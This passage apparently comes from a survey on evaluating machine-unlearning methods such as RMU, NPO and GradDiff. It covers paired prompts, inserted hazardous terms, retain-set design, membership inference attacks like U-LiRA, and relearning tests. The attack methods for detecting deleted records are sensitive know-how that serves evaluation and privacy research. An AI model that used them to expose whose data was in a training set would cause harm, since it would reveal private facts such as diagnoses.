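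The results include no control score for the original model on paired prompts, although that model also changes its answers when it gets two questions. Asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr-7B began with a prime number p and an integer a. When a question about norovirus came first, it began its explanation of the theorem with a product of prime factors. That change would count as a loss in the score, even though no unlearning had taken place. Some of the fall in the table therefore comes from the longer prompt, but it is impossible to tell how much without the control score.

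### A forbidden term among the wrong answers

Thaker and colleagues' second change does have a control. They took the MMLU questions in WMDP's retain test and replaced a random wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget data. They first removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been a right answer to those. The remaining questions and their correct options stayed the same. If anything, the task became easier, since a virus is rarely a plausible answer in subjects such as algebra, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher.

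RMU lost 28 points across MMLU and nearly 30 in college biology. A version with latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, fell below chance in every category the team reported. The original model improved, so the term does not confuse every model.

RMU's design suggests a reason. It scrambles the activations for hazardous text, and a language model processes later words partly by using the activations of earlier ones. A single hazardous term can therefore disrupt how the model processes a whole question. If so, the model can still do algebra, but not while the term is in the prompt.

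Later tests found the same weakness in RMU, but the size of the drop varied. Hu and colleagues drew the replacement at random from a list of specialist terms in WMDP's forget articles, and RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Many of those terms must be rarer than "SARS-CoV-2", which may explain the smaller loss. Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB all stayed within a point of their original accuracy. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured 56.4% for RMU on ordinary MMLU questions, 51.5% when they inserted material related to the forget set, and 29.4%, close to chance, when they put a complete WMDP question first. Their RMU model could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity".

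So the finding about RMU has replicated outside the original team, but it doesn't apply to unlearning methods in general. It also makes RMU look worse than it did in the comparison of twelve methods by Fan's team, where NPO damaged written answers much more than RMU did. NPO's damage appears on ordinary prompts, whereas RMU's depends on what else the prompt contains.

### Methods fitted to the test questions

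Some methods may score well because of how a suite happens to word its questions. Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this with a filter that does no unlearning. It searches the question and the model's reply for the full name of any author in TOFU's forget set, and if it finds one, replaces the reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." The filter blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 399 of 400 in the largest, missing one where the question and answer used only the author's surname. It blocked no retained questions.

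The filter works because each TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name. A real user could ask about "the Kazakh novelist we discussed earlier" without using the name. The near-perfect figures are rates of correct blocking, not TOFU's own scores. The filter gives any answer containing a blocked name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined, and therefore forget quality too. The result should mainly concern people who use TOFU's questions without its statistical test.

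ECO's classifier relied on a less obvious quirk of the WMDP test prompts. The testing software puts a line before each question, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by a subject. The subject contains the word "college", as in "college biology", for many of the MMLU questions used as the retain test, but not for WMDP's hazardous questions. ECO's developers had trained the classifier on the test questions instead of the forget articles that WMDP provides, and it had learned to use that word to tell the two groups apart. It separated them perfectly when the line was included, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, when the line was removed. This criticism concerns the first version of the ECO paper.

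Thaker and colleagues built a classifier to flag prompts for blocking. When they trained it on WMDP's articles, it did no better than chance, because scraped articles look nothing like exam questions. They then trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. Blocking the prompts it flagged reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%. RMU did much better on cybersecurity, reducing accuracy to 28.2%, compared with 39.8% for the classifier. Such a filter may be a reasonable product, but its score doesn't show how well it would handle real users' questions, because its training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

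Methods that change the weights can also fit the form of a question. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, introduced a suite called SUITE, which covers four real topics, among them the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For each topic they wrote 25 facts and asked for them in different ways:

- A direct question names the topic, as in how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart.
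- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and asks how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, training on direct questions only. A fact counted as known if the model gave it in response to any rewording of the question. RMU appeared to leave only 4% of the facts when the test used direct questions. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reverse questions alone gave 100%. NPO went from 16% on direct questions to 92% on reverse ones. GradDiff changed much less, from 0% to 8%.

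The indirect questions are better evidence than the reverse question. Someone who knows only that *Challenger* broke apart in flight can answer the reverse question without having learned the number 73. The model was supposed to forget that about the disaster too, but it isn't the specific fact on the list. The number is harder to guess from an indirect question, and RMU's model evidently still had it in most cases.

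### How close the retain questions are

How much damage unlearning appears to do depends on which questions the tester uses. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reprint, RMU lowered Zephyr's average on MMLU only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On MMLU's virology questions, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. MMLU covers so many subjects that a collapse in one barely affects the average.

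An experiment on image classifiers shows the arithmetic clearly. In Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, a model sorts photographs of 100 kinds of thing into 20 broad groups, and has to forget aquarium fish. The researchers score the other four kinds of fish separately from the remaining 95 kinds. After unlearning with a method called DELETE, accuracy was 2.8% on the other fish, down from 80.0%, and 82.1% on everything else, down from 85.3%. Averaged over all 99 retained kinds, this is:

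$$\frac{4\times 2.8+95\times 82.1}{99}\approx 78.9$$

The original model averaged 85.1, so a report that gave only the average would show a loss of about six points, even though the unlearned model had almost stopped recognising fish.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, looked for the same kind of loss around WMDP. They had GPT-5.2 identify 25 categories in the hazardous biology questions and write four harmless questions for each, about matters such as how a pathogen's proteins work or how laboratories diagnose an infection. They did the same for cybersecurity. Their biology results for Zephyr-7B, in percent, were:

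| Model | Hazardous questions | All of MMLU | MMLU school and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

RMU lost about one point on MMLU, three on MMLU's biology questions and 51 on the boundary questions. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so chance can't explain the 51-point drop. The top method also depends on the retain test, with RMU first on MMLU and SimNPO first on the boundary questions. But SimNPO had removed much less of the hazardous knowledge, so its lead there isn't a fair comparison.

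A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology questions. The prompt specified PhD-level questions, yet Zephyr answered 98% of the biology set correctly, compared with only 72% of MMLU's school and college biology questions. Either the set is easier than intended or the wrong options give the answer away, as in WMDP, where the longest option is often correct. Zephyr's original score of 98% therefore probably overstates what it knew.

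A low boundary score also doesn't prove that knowledge has gone. The boundary questions deliberately copy the vocabulary of the hazardous ones, and the option swaps showed how badly RMU reacts to vocabulary. The clearest case is ELM, which trains a model to write about a hazardous subject as a novice would. Its boundary score rose from 28% to 93% when a few other boundary questions and their answers came before each test question. Those examples couldn't have taught it so many unrelated facts, so the model must have had most of the knowledge all along. The same change lowered RMU's score from 47% to 25%. Whether a model has lost the knowledge or just fails to use it hardly matters to a biologist who gets a useless answer, but it does matter to anyone who wants to repair the model.

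In their *Challenger* test, Peleg and colleagues varied how retain questions resembled the forget questions. They arranged retain questions in 16 tiers by subject, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. They also added questions that share only the wording of the forget questions, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, and questions that share only a term, such as the depth of the ocean trench called Challenger Deep. One of the methods, JensUn, trains the model to refuse forget questions and to match the original model's predictions on retain data. These are the percentages of correct answers after the methods had trained on direct questions.

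| Retain questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | JensUn | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shuttle, other facts | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Close subjects (tiers 1–5) | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| More distant subjects (tiers 6–15) | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Same wording, unrelated subject | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| Same term, unrelated subject | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
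| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

NPO, JensUn and RMU barely reduce the model's general knowledge, but with JensUn and RMU the model loses everything it knew about the shuttle. The damage from these two methods is very local, since it had nearly disappeared by the next group of subjects.

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes neighbours that are directly linked to the forgotten subject, neighbours that resemble it, and questions that only share its wording. It cites earlier research to say that similarly worded questions are affected most. In Peleg and colleagues' results, every method in the table lost more on other facts about the shuttle than on questions with shared wording, where losses reached 30 points. Which kind of neighbour suffers most may depend on the training questions. TOFU-style questions follow a few fixed patterns, so a method that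 trains on them has more opportunity to unlearn the pattern itself.

RMU lost 14 points on shared terms, and it was triggered by "Challenger" wherever the word was capitalized but not by "challenger" in lower case. This fits the explanation of the option swaps, because language models usually represent the two forms with different tokens.

### Facts that both sets contain

Neighbour questions still rely on each fact belonging to either the forget set or the retain set. A newspaper might ask a company to delete its report of an earthquake while Wikipedia's account of it stays in the training data. The model should forget the newspaper's wording and anything only the newspaper reported, but keep the magnitude and date, which are also in Wikipedia's account.

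Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark around this case. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents with different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve who appear nowhere else. The model has to forget one document. Since the professors are invented, the team could train Llama-3-8B on the other four documents and see exactly what a model can answer without training on the fifth.

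| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five | Facts only in retained documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

The first three columns show ROUGE scores, and the last shows an average over six standard tests. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the document to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

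The retrained model lost almost nothing on the shared facts, so the unlearned models' losses there are not a proper consequence of deletion. In all nine configurations tested, the unlearned models fell further below the retrained model on the shared facts than on facts found only in retained documents. This is to be expected from the methods' design. Gradient ascent, for example, lowers the probability of every sentence in the forgotten document, including sentences about the sixty shared professors, and its loss does not account for other documents that support those facts. The methods did little damage to general ability, where the task vector method's score matched the original model's exactly.

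The team stopped each method after the first pass in which its score on the third column fell below 70, so some loss in that column is built into the experiment. The results still support a negative conclusion, because when the methods were stopped they had already damaged the retained knowledge and were still far from the retrained model's score of 5.2 on the forgotten facts. Stopping earlier would probably have preserved more knowledge but left more of the target facts in place. All the methods used the same learning rate, so tuning each one separately might have produced better results.

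### What the method trains on to preserve knowledge

Unlike retain test questions, retain training data changes the model as well as the measurement. Many methods use general text, on the theory that any ordinary writing will preserve the model's abilities. *Opt-Out* (2024) argued that general text can't teach a model to separate facts about one person from facts about another. It instead built its retain data from ten neighbours of each forgotten person, chosen from people with popular Wikipedia pages that link to the forgotten person's page and are linked from it.

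Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, had Llama-2-7B forget celebrities from RWKU, using facts about related people as retain training data, and then repeated the runs with general Wikipedia text instead. With the Wikipedia text, the score on questions about neighbours fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another, while forgetting improved by only 0.003 and 0.005. The drops support the argument for training on neighbours, but they are small compared with the total damage, since the original model scored 0.690. The paper makes only two comparisons, averaged over eight celebrities, and gives no figures for variation between runs, so it can't establish much more than the direction of the effect.

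Changing the whole training set had a far larger effect in Peleg and colleagues' experiment. Their first version contained direct forget questions and retain questions about related subjects. The fuller version added reverse questions to the forget data and expanded the retain data with other facts about the shuttle, similarly worded questions, shared terms and general knowledge. They tested both versions on held-out questions.

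| Method | Facts still known, first version | Facts still known, fuller version | Retain score, first version | Retain score, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

The original model's retain score was 51.1%. With the first version of the data, GradDiff retained much less than NPO. With the fuller version, it retained more than NPO and also forgot more, so changing the data alone reversed the ranking on retention. The experiment changed the forget data and the retain data together, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal. The fuller training set also contains the same kinds of questions as the test, which gives it an advantage over data prepared without knowledge of the test. The results cover only one topic and one model.

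The same experiment measures the effect of scoring a method on the retain questions it trained on. For subjects close to the disaster, NPO scored 76.5% on its own training questions, compared with 27.7% for the original model. On new questions about the same range of subjects, it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original model. NPO had taught the model the answers to the training questions but damaged its knowledge of related facts. A tester who used only the training questions would have reported a 49-point gain and missed the 15-point loss on new questions.

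GradDiff showed the same pattern, with 44.9% on training questions and 13.6% on new ones. RMU and JensUn didn't, because their retain losses train the model to match its old behaviour instead of learning the correct answers. Comparing scores on trained retain questions therefore favours methods that train on the correct answers, for a reason unrelated to preserving knowledge. TOFU has this weakness by design, because its retain questions are also training data.

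### When neighbouring knowledge ought to go

A developer could object that some of these losses are desirable. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making biological weapons may be glad that it has also become bad at virology, and a test that requires perfect virology answers would then mark the method down for a result the developer wanted.

The objection is fair for neighbour questions, whose answers may be part of what the model should forget. It does not apply to the paired questions or the swapped options. No view about what a model should forget implies that it should fail at algebra because a wrong answer mentions a virus.

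A claim of deletion can be tested against a model retrained without the forget set. Unlearning should preserve the facts that the retrained model still answers correctly and remove those it no longer can. On DUSK, this makes clear whether each group of facts should be kept or removed. The retrained model also provides a better baseline than the original model. On facts found only in the retained documents, the original model scored 88.7 and the retrained model scored 84.8, so an unlearning method that loses about four points there has done about as well as retraining.

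Cheng and colleagues treat zero accuracy on aquarium fish as the ideal because they want to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible. A model retrained without those photographs would probably still put most of them in the "fish" group, because it would have learned what fish look like from the other four kinds. If someone had asked to have the photographs deleted, zero accuracy would be over-unlearning.

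A retrained model can serve as the reference only if someone has specified the forget set exactly and can afford to train a model without it. Neither condition holds for RWKU. A model must forget a celebrity but remember related people, even though some facts are about both, such as whom a singer married. Thaker and colleagues note that RWKU's baseline methods failed to do well on both sets at once, and it isn't clear that any method could. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing RWKU's neighbours with unrelated subjects such as car brands. A model can remember those and still forget the target, but questions about them can't detect damage to closely related knowledge.

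For hazardous knowledge, a retrained model is the wrong standard, and the developer has to decide what is safe to disclose. One usable rule, from Ling and colleagues, is that an answer is benign if it neither conveys the knowledge to be removed nor helps anyone infer or find it. Hu and colleagues regard the question of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines as ambiguous, because the drug's active ingredient can also serve as a weapon. By Ling and colleagues' rule, the model should answer, since a yes or no about migraines is of no use to an attacker, but it should not explain how manufacturers purify the toxin. Reasonable experts would disagree about many questions that fall between these two, so a suite needs to publish its labels for others to dispute.

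Some prompts can't be divided. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions that compare *Harry Potter* with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring reflect the corrupting influence of power. They tested models that were supposed to have forgotten only *Harry Potter*. More than 80% of the replies scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. This is a real loss, because a good reply could still discuss the Ring. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what the reply should say about the wand. A retrained model might invent something, but a developer might prefer the model to admit that it doesn't know.

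## Testing for traces of the deleted examples with weak and strong attackers

Most of the tests so far look for the content of the forgotten material. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may also want to keep others from finding out that the company trained on it. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned the diagnosis. Membership inference attacks test whether a model still reveals that a record was used in training.

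### How the basic attack works

The attacker gives each example a score, usually the model's loss, which tends to be lower on examples the model trained on. The attacker also needs a comparison group of similar examples that the model never saw. The simplest attack sets one threshold and guesses that every example with a loss below it was in the training data.

The attack's accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers often report an AUC, which covers all thresholds. Here the AUC is the probability that a random forgotten example has a lower loss than a random unseen one. Suppose four forgotten examples have losses of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, and four unseen examples have losses of 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The forgotten example has the lower loss in 8 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

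An AUC of 0.5 is ideal only if the attack couldn't tell the two groups apart on a model trained on neither. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) reports a case where it could. The attack was run on small networks trained on a German credit dataset, with ten records to forget, and it was right 70% of the time on retrained models that had never seen those records. Every run used the same ten records, so averaging over training seeds couldn't remove the difference between the groups. Among the four unlearning methods, NegGrad+, a close relative of GradDiff, brought the attack's accuracy closest to 50%, at 64%. But that was also the furthest from the retrained models' 70%, which plain fine-tuning on the remaining data matched.

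### MUSE's privacy leakage score

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, correct for such mismatches by comparing the AUC with that of a retrained model:

$$\text{privacy leakage}=100\times\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Their attack, Min-K% Prob, scores a text by its least likely tokens. Their AUC runs in the opposite direction from the one above, so it is near 0 when the forgotten texts look much more familiar than the unseen ones and near 1 when they look much less familiar. On the news articles, it was about 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one. A negative leakage score therefore means too little forgetting, and a positive one means too much.

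| Model | Leakage, news | Utility, news | Leakage, books | Utility, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 55.2 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 108.1 | 27.3 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 105.8 | 40.5 | −30.8 | 22.8 |

Gradient ascent has the best leakage score on the news articles, but its utility is zero. GradDiff and NPO with a retain loss forget far too much on the news articles and too little on the books, so a claim that either method "over-unlearns" wouldn't replicate even within MUSE.

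The comparison group may explain part of that reversal. The two models with no utility left both score about −25 on the books. If their AUC was 0.5, as one might expect of models that assign every text a similar probability, the retrained model's must have been about 0.67. That would mean the unseen texts were a poor match for the *Harry Potter* books. The choice of texts also matters because Min-K% Prob can vary widely from one random sample to another, as *EvoMU* warns.

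### A separate attacker for each example

An attacker with one threshold treats a loss of 1.1 the same way for every record. But some records are harder to predict than others, and a stronger attacker takes this into account by training reference models. Some of these never see the record, while others train on it and then unlearn it. For the four forgotten records above, the average losses might be as follows, each with a standard deviation of 0.3:

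| Record | Loss in the model under attack | Average in models that never saw it | Average in models that unlearned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Record C is unusual, and a model trained without it would hardly ever have a loss as low as 1.1 on it. If the losses follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.1 is about 500 million times as likely in a model that was trained on C and then unlearned it as in one trained without it. The attacker can only guess about A, B and D. The person behind record C therefore has no protection, even though the attacker's average accuracy across the four records would be only 62.5% with equal numbers of unlearned and unseen cases.

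U-LiRA, the best-known attack of this kind, makes the same calculation:

$$P(\text{unlearned})=\frac{N(s;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{N(s;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+N(s;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

Here s is the example's score in the model under attack, and N is the height of a bell curve at s. One curve (u) has the mean and variance of the example's scores in reference models that unlearned it, and the other (r) has the mean and variance of its scores in models that never saw it.

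Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compared U-LiRA with the best attack they could find that applies the same rule to every example. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ran unlearning on each one 40 times. Each run removed 200 images from one class. This gave U-LiRA 128 reference models of each kind for every image.

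Without unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best methods, SCRUB and an approach that pushes many weights towards zero, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simple attack's. The earlier papers had therefore overestimated the protection, but an average accuracy of at most about 65% is still far below the original 78%. Accuracy also varied widely between images, and every method made some of the forgotten images easier to detect than before unlearning.

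Unlearning also affected the privacy of people who had not asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, U-LiRA became better at detecting nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues suggest that methods that keep training on the retained data overfit to it, which makes those examples easier to recognise.

These classifiers were fairly easy targets. They reached only 73% accuracy on new images, partly because the team had turned off data augmentation, which normally reduces overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack U-LiRA is based on loses much of its advantage on models that are well protected against overfitting. The set of examples it flags as most exposed also changes from run to run, though its ranking of examples by risk stays informative. So the finding that some examples are much more exposed than others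 is more reliable than a list of which ones they are.

### The 2023 competition

The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition also attacked each example separately, but at a larger scale. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part. The competition used a model that guesses age from photographs of faces, and each team's method had to make it forget some of the people, who made up about 2% of the training data. The organisers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

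For each forgotten photograph, they tried many thresholds for telling the two groups of models apart, as well as pairs of thresholds, and kept the most successful rule. If that rule wrongly labels a share a of one group and b of the other, then:

$$\varepsilon=\max\left(\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right)$$

This estimates the ε in the definition of approximate unlearning based on differential privacy. If the rule is wrong 10% of the time on each group and δ is negligible, ε is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The points for a photograph halve with each full 0.5 of ε, so this photograph would get a sixteenth of the maximum. The organisers averaged the points over all photographs, then multiplied the average by the ratio of the model's accuracy to that of a retrained model, once for the retained photographs and once for new ones.

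After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven leading entries and several older methods more thoroughly. Their most careful test used 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models in each of 20 repetitions. Most versions that needed less compute ranked the methods in the same order. The exception was the version that needed the least, which the competition had used. It started all 512 runs from a single original model and underrated the entry by a team named Fanchuan, perhaps because that method adds little randomness of its own. Lanyon and colleagues later described the same weakness in experiments with only one training seed.

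Other changes did affect the order:

- An entry named Sebastian, which resets 99% of the weights in most layers and retrains, was best at forgetting but lost the most when utility counted too.
- A simple attack on the losses produced a different order from the full test. Even after 500 repetitions, however, its results were too uncertain to say much about individual entries.
- Methods with about the same accuracy on the forget set could have very different forgetting scores.
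- On a dataset of handwritten characters, an older method, Random Label, overtook some of the leading entries. The team found no good settings for Fanchuan among the 27 they tried. Sebastian did best of all when every method kept its old settings.

Several leading entries beat the older methods on faces, but their inventors had spent months improving that score. Triantafillou and colleagues partly compensated by tuning the older methods on it too. The handwriting results are a better guide to what a new user could expect, although more tuning might have changed them.

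The two studies differ somewhat on whether a simple attack is enough to rank methods. Hayes and colleagues found that both attacks ranked methods in a similar order, and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this to justify using only simple attacks. This seems reasonable when the differences between methods are large, but the competition gives some reason to doubt it for leading methods with similar scores.

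### How forgetting too much gives an example away

Hayes and colleagues also attacked a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, split equally among random strings, invented private details and false answers. Then they unlearned one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false answers.

Over-unlearning made the random strings detectable again. After two passes of unlearning, their losses were similar to those in models never trained on them, and the attack became much less accurate. But the losses kept rising, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. An abnormally high loss reveals a deleted example just as an abnormally low one does, which is also why GradDiff scored so low on privacy on TOFU.

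It is difficult to stop unlearning at the right moment because examples reach that point at different times. The team tried skipping each string once its probability fell below its average in models that hadn't seen it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the other strings kept lowering the probability of the skipped ones.

The PaLM 2 figures may overstate the traces of the deleted examples. The unlearned models had trained on all 300 added examples and then unlearned only 100, whereas the comparison models had trained on none of them. Some of the attack's success could therefore come from the other 200 examples, which a properly retrained model would also have trained on.

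*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that a standard refusal, like an extremely high loss, can strongly indicate that something was in the forget set. If a chatbot discusses every local doctor except one, users can guess who asked for deletion. This leak may be acceptable for suppression, since the public already knows that developers block weapons protocols, but it defeats the purpose of a private deletion request.

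An attacker with access to the model both before and after deletion can learn more. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. On a small language model, Pythia-70m, and a dataset of film reviews, the attack's F1 score for identifying forgotten examples was 71% after full retraining and 56% after gradient ascent. F1 combines how many forgotten examples the attack finds with how often it is right. The retrained model was not trained on the deleted data, so the attack probably also relies on the original model's outputs. If so, even exact unlearning offers no protection against someone who saved those outputs. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing the two models also exposes retained data.

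### Traces in the inner layers

A model could pass a test on its outputs and still treat the forgotten examples differently internally. Cosma and Finke looked for such differences in small networks trained on ten datasets of tabular records, such as incomes and medical measurements. They used four methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. In all 12 combinations of method and percentage, the average accuracy of a simple membership attack was between 45% and 55%.

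They then compared the activations just before the output layer in the unlearned and retrained models. For each record, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Their main measure is:

$$M_2=\text{mean similarity on forgotten records}-\text{median similarity on retained records}$$

M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 10. Cosma and Finke conclude that traces remained. However, the gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and the formula may have produced some of them because it subtracts a median from a mean. A few records with unusually low similarity lower a mean but hardly move a median, so M₂ could be negative even if forgotten and retained records had the same distribution of similarities.

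When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both groups, only 3 of the 12 gaps remained significant on a simpler statistical test that had found all 12 significant, and 5 changed sign. They also compared pairs of retrained models and found values of M₂ centred near zero. But those pairs started from different random weights, whereas the unlearned and retrained models in the main experiment shared a starting point, so this check doesn't fully answer the objection. When the team trained in small batches, as nearly everyone does in practice, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods.

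The evidence for leftover traces is therefore weak, except perhaps for NegGrad+ with 1% of records removed, where the gap was largest and remained after the change to means. Cosma and Finke say they have not shown a risk that an outsider could exploit through these models' outputs. Their membership attack was also a weak one that used a single threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that such traces would escape U-LiRA.

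A second measure, M₄, can be computed without a retrained model. It ranks how closely a forgotten record resembles its nearest retained neighbour, and its expected value is 0.5. On a set of face photographs, M₄ was 0.94 before unlearning when 1% of the images were to be forgotten, and no method brought it to 0.5. But on the tabular data, retrained models had about the same M₄ as unlearned ones. M₄ therefore mostly reflected the shape of each dataset, and a value like 0.94 is hard to interpret without the retrained model's value for comparison.

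### The cost of a strong attack

Per-example attacks take a lot of compute because they need reference models. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that a standard version takes about 4.8 GPU-hours per example. The paper's own version trains only one model with the example and one without, then tests both on many altered copies of the image. It took about 0.5 GPU-hours and was almost as accurate.

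Results reported for U-LiRA may come from attacks of very different strength. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) used 128 reference models, while *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained three of each kind. A standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by almost half, compared with about 6% for 128 values. The three-model attack was still right 67.7% of the time against the best method in that study, and a full-strength version might do better.

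Even a full-strength attack can miss a trace if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case with two separate peaks in which U-LiRA was correct about 58% of the time, while an attack that made no assumption about the shape of the distribution reached almost 80%. So a successful attack is good evidence of a trace, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none exists. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference only to set a lower limit on ε for this reason. The limit was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often in the tens or higher for methods without one. At ε = 10, some outcome is about 22,000 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

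None of these results carries over directly to the pretraining data of a large language model. The image classifiers were trained on each example dozens of times, and PaLM 2 was fine-tuned for 15 passes over the added examples. A document that appears once among trillions of words probably leaves a much fainter trace, and nobody can afford 128 pretraining runs to measure it. The full attack is feasible on TOFU. At the ten minutes per model that Lanyon and colleagues needed, training 256 reference models would take less than two days, plus the time for unlearning.

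## Training or compressing the model after unlearning

An unlearned model can fail every question about the forgotten material and still hold much of it in its weights. To check for this, researchers train the model a little more (relearning) or compress its weights (quantization), then test it again. Researchers mostly use these methods to check unlearned models, but Dorna and colleagues used both to check metrics.

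### What a fast return shows

Relearning tests compare how quickly an unlearned model and a model retrained without the removed data learn that data. If the unlearned model learns it faster, it probably retained some of it, much as people who seem to have forgotten their school Spanish usually pick it up faster than beginners do.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran such a comparison on TOFU. Llama-3.2-1B models had to forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. The tester, who had the models' weights, then trained each model for up to ten passes on TOFU's questions and answers about all 200. The scores are extraction strength on the forgotten authors, and a higher score means more of each answer can be recovered.

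| Further training | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 pass | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 3 passes | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 |
| 5 passes | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| 10 passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

Before the extra training, RMU looked like the better method, with a score lower than the retrained model's. After one pass, RMU scored higher than the retrained model did after ten. NPO took about five passes to reach that level. By the tenth pass, the retrained model had also learned a good deal, and the gap between RMU and NPO had shrunk from 0.53 to 0.18. A longer test would eventually bring all three models close to 1, making it impossible to tell them apart.

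A model might also relearn quickly for reasons unrelated to memory, for instance because unlearning left its weights in a state where any new fact is easy to learn. Further training that leaves out the forgotten facts avoids this problem. The same team trained a gradient ascent model, whose utility had fallen to zero, for one pass on only the 180 remaining authors. Its extraction strength on the forgotten authors rose from 0.033 to 0.392, while the retrained model stayed at about 0.06 after the same training. The extra data contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

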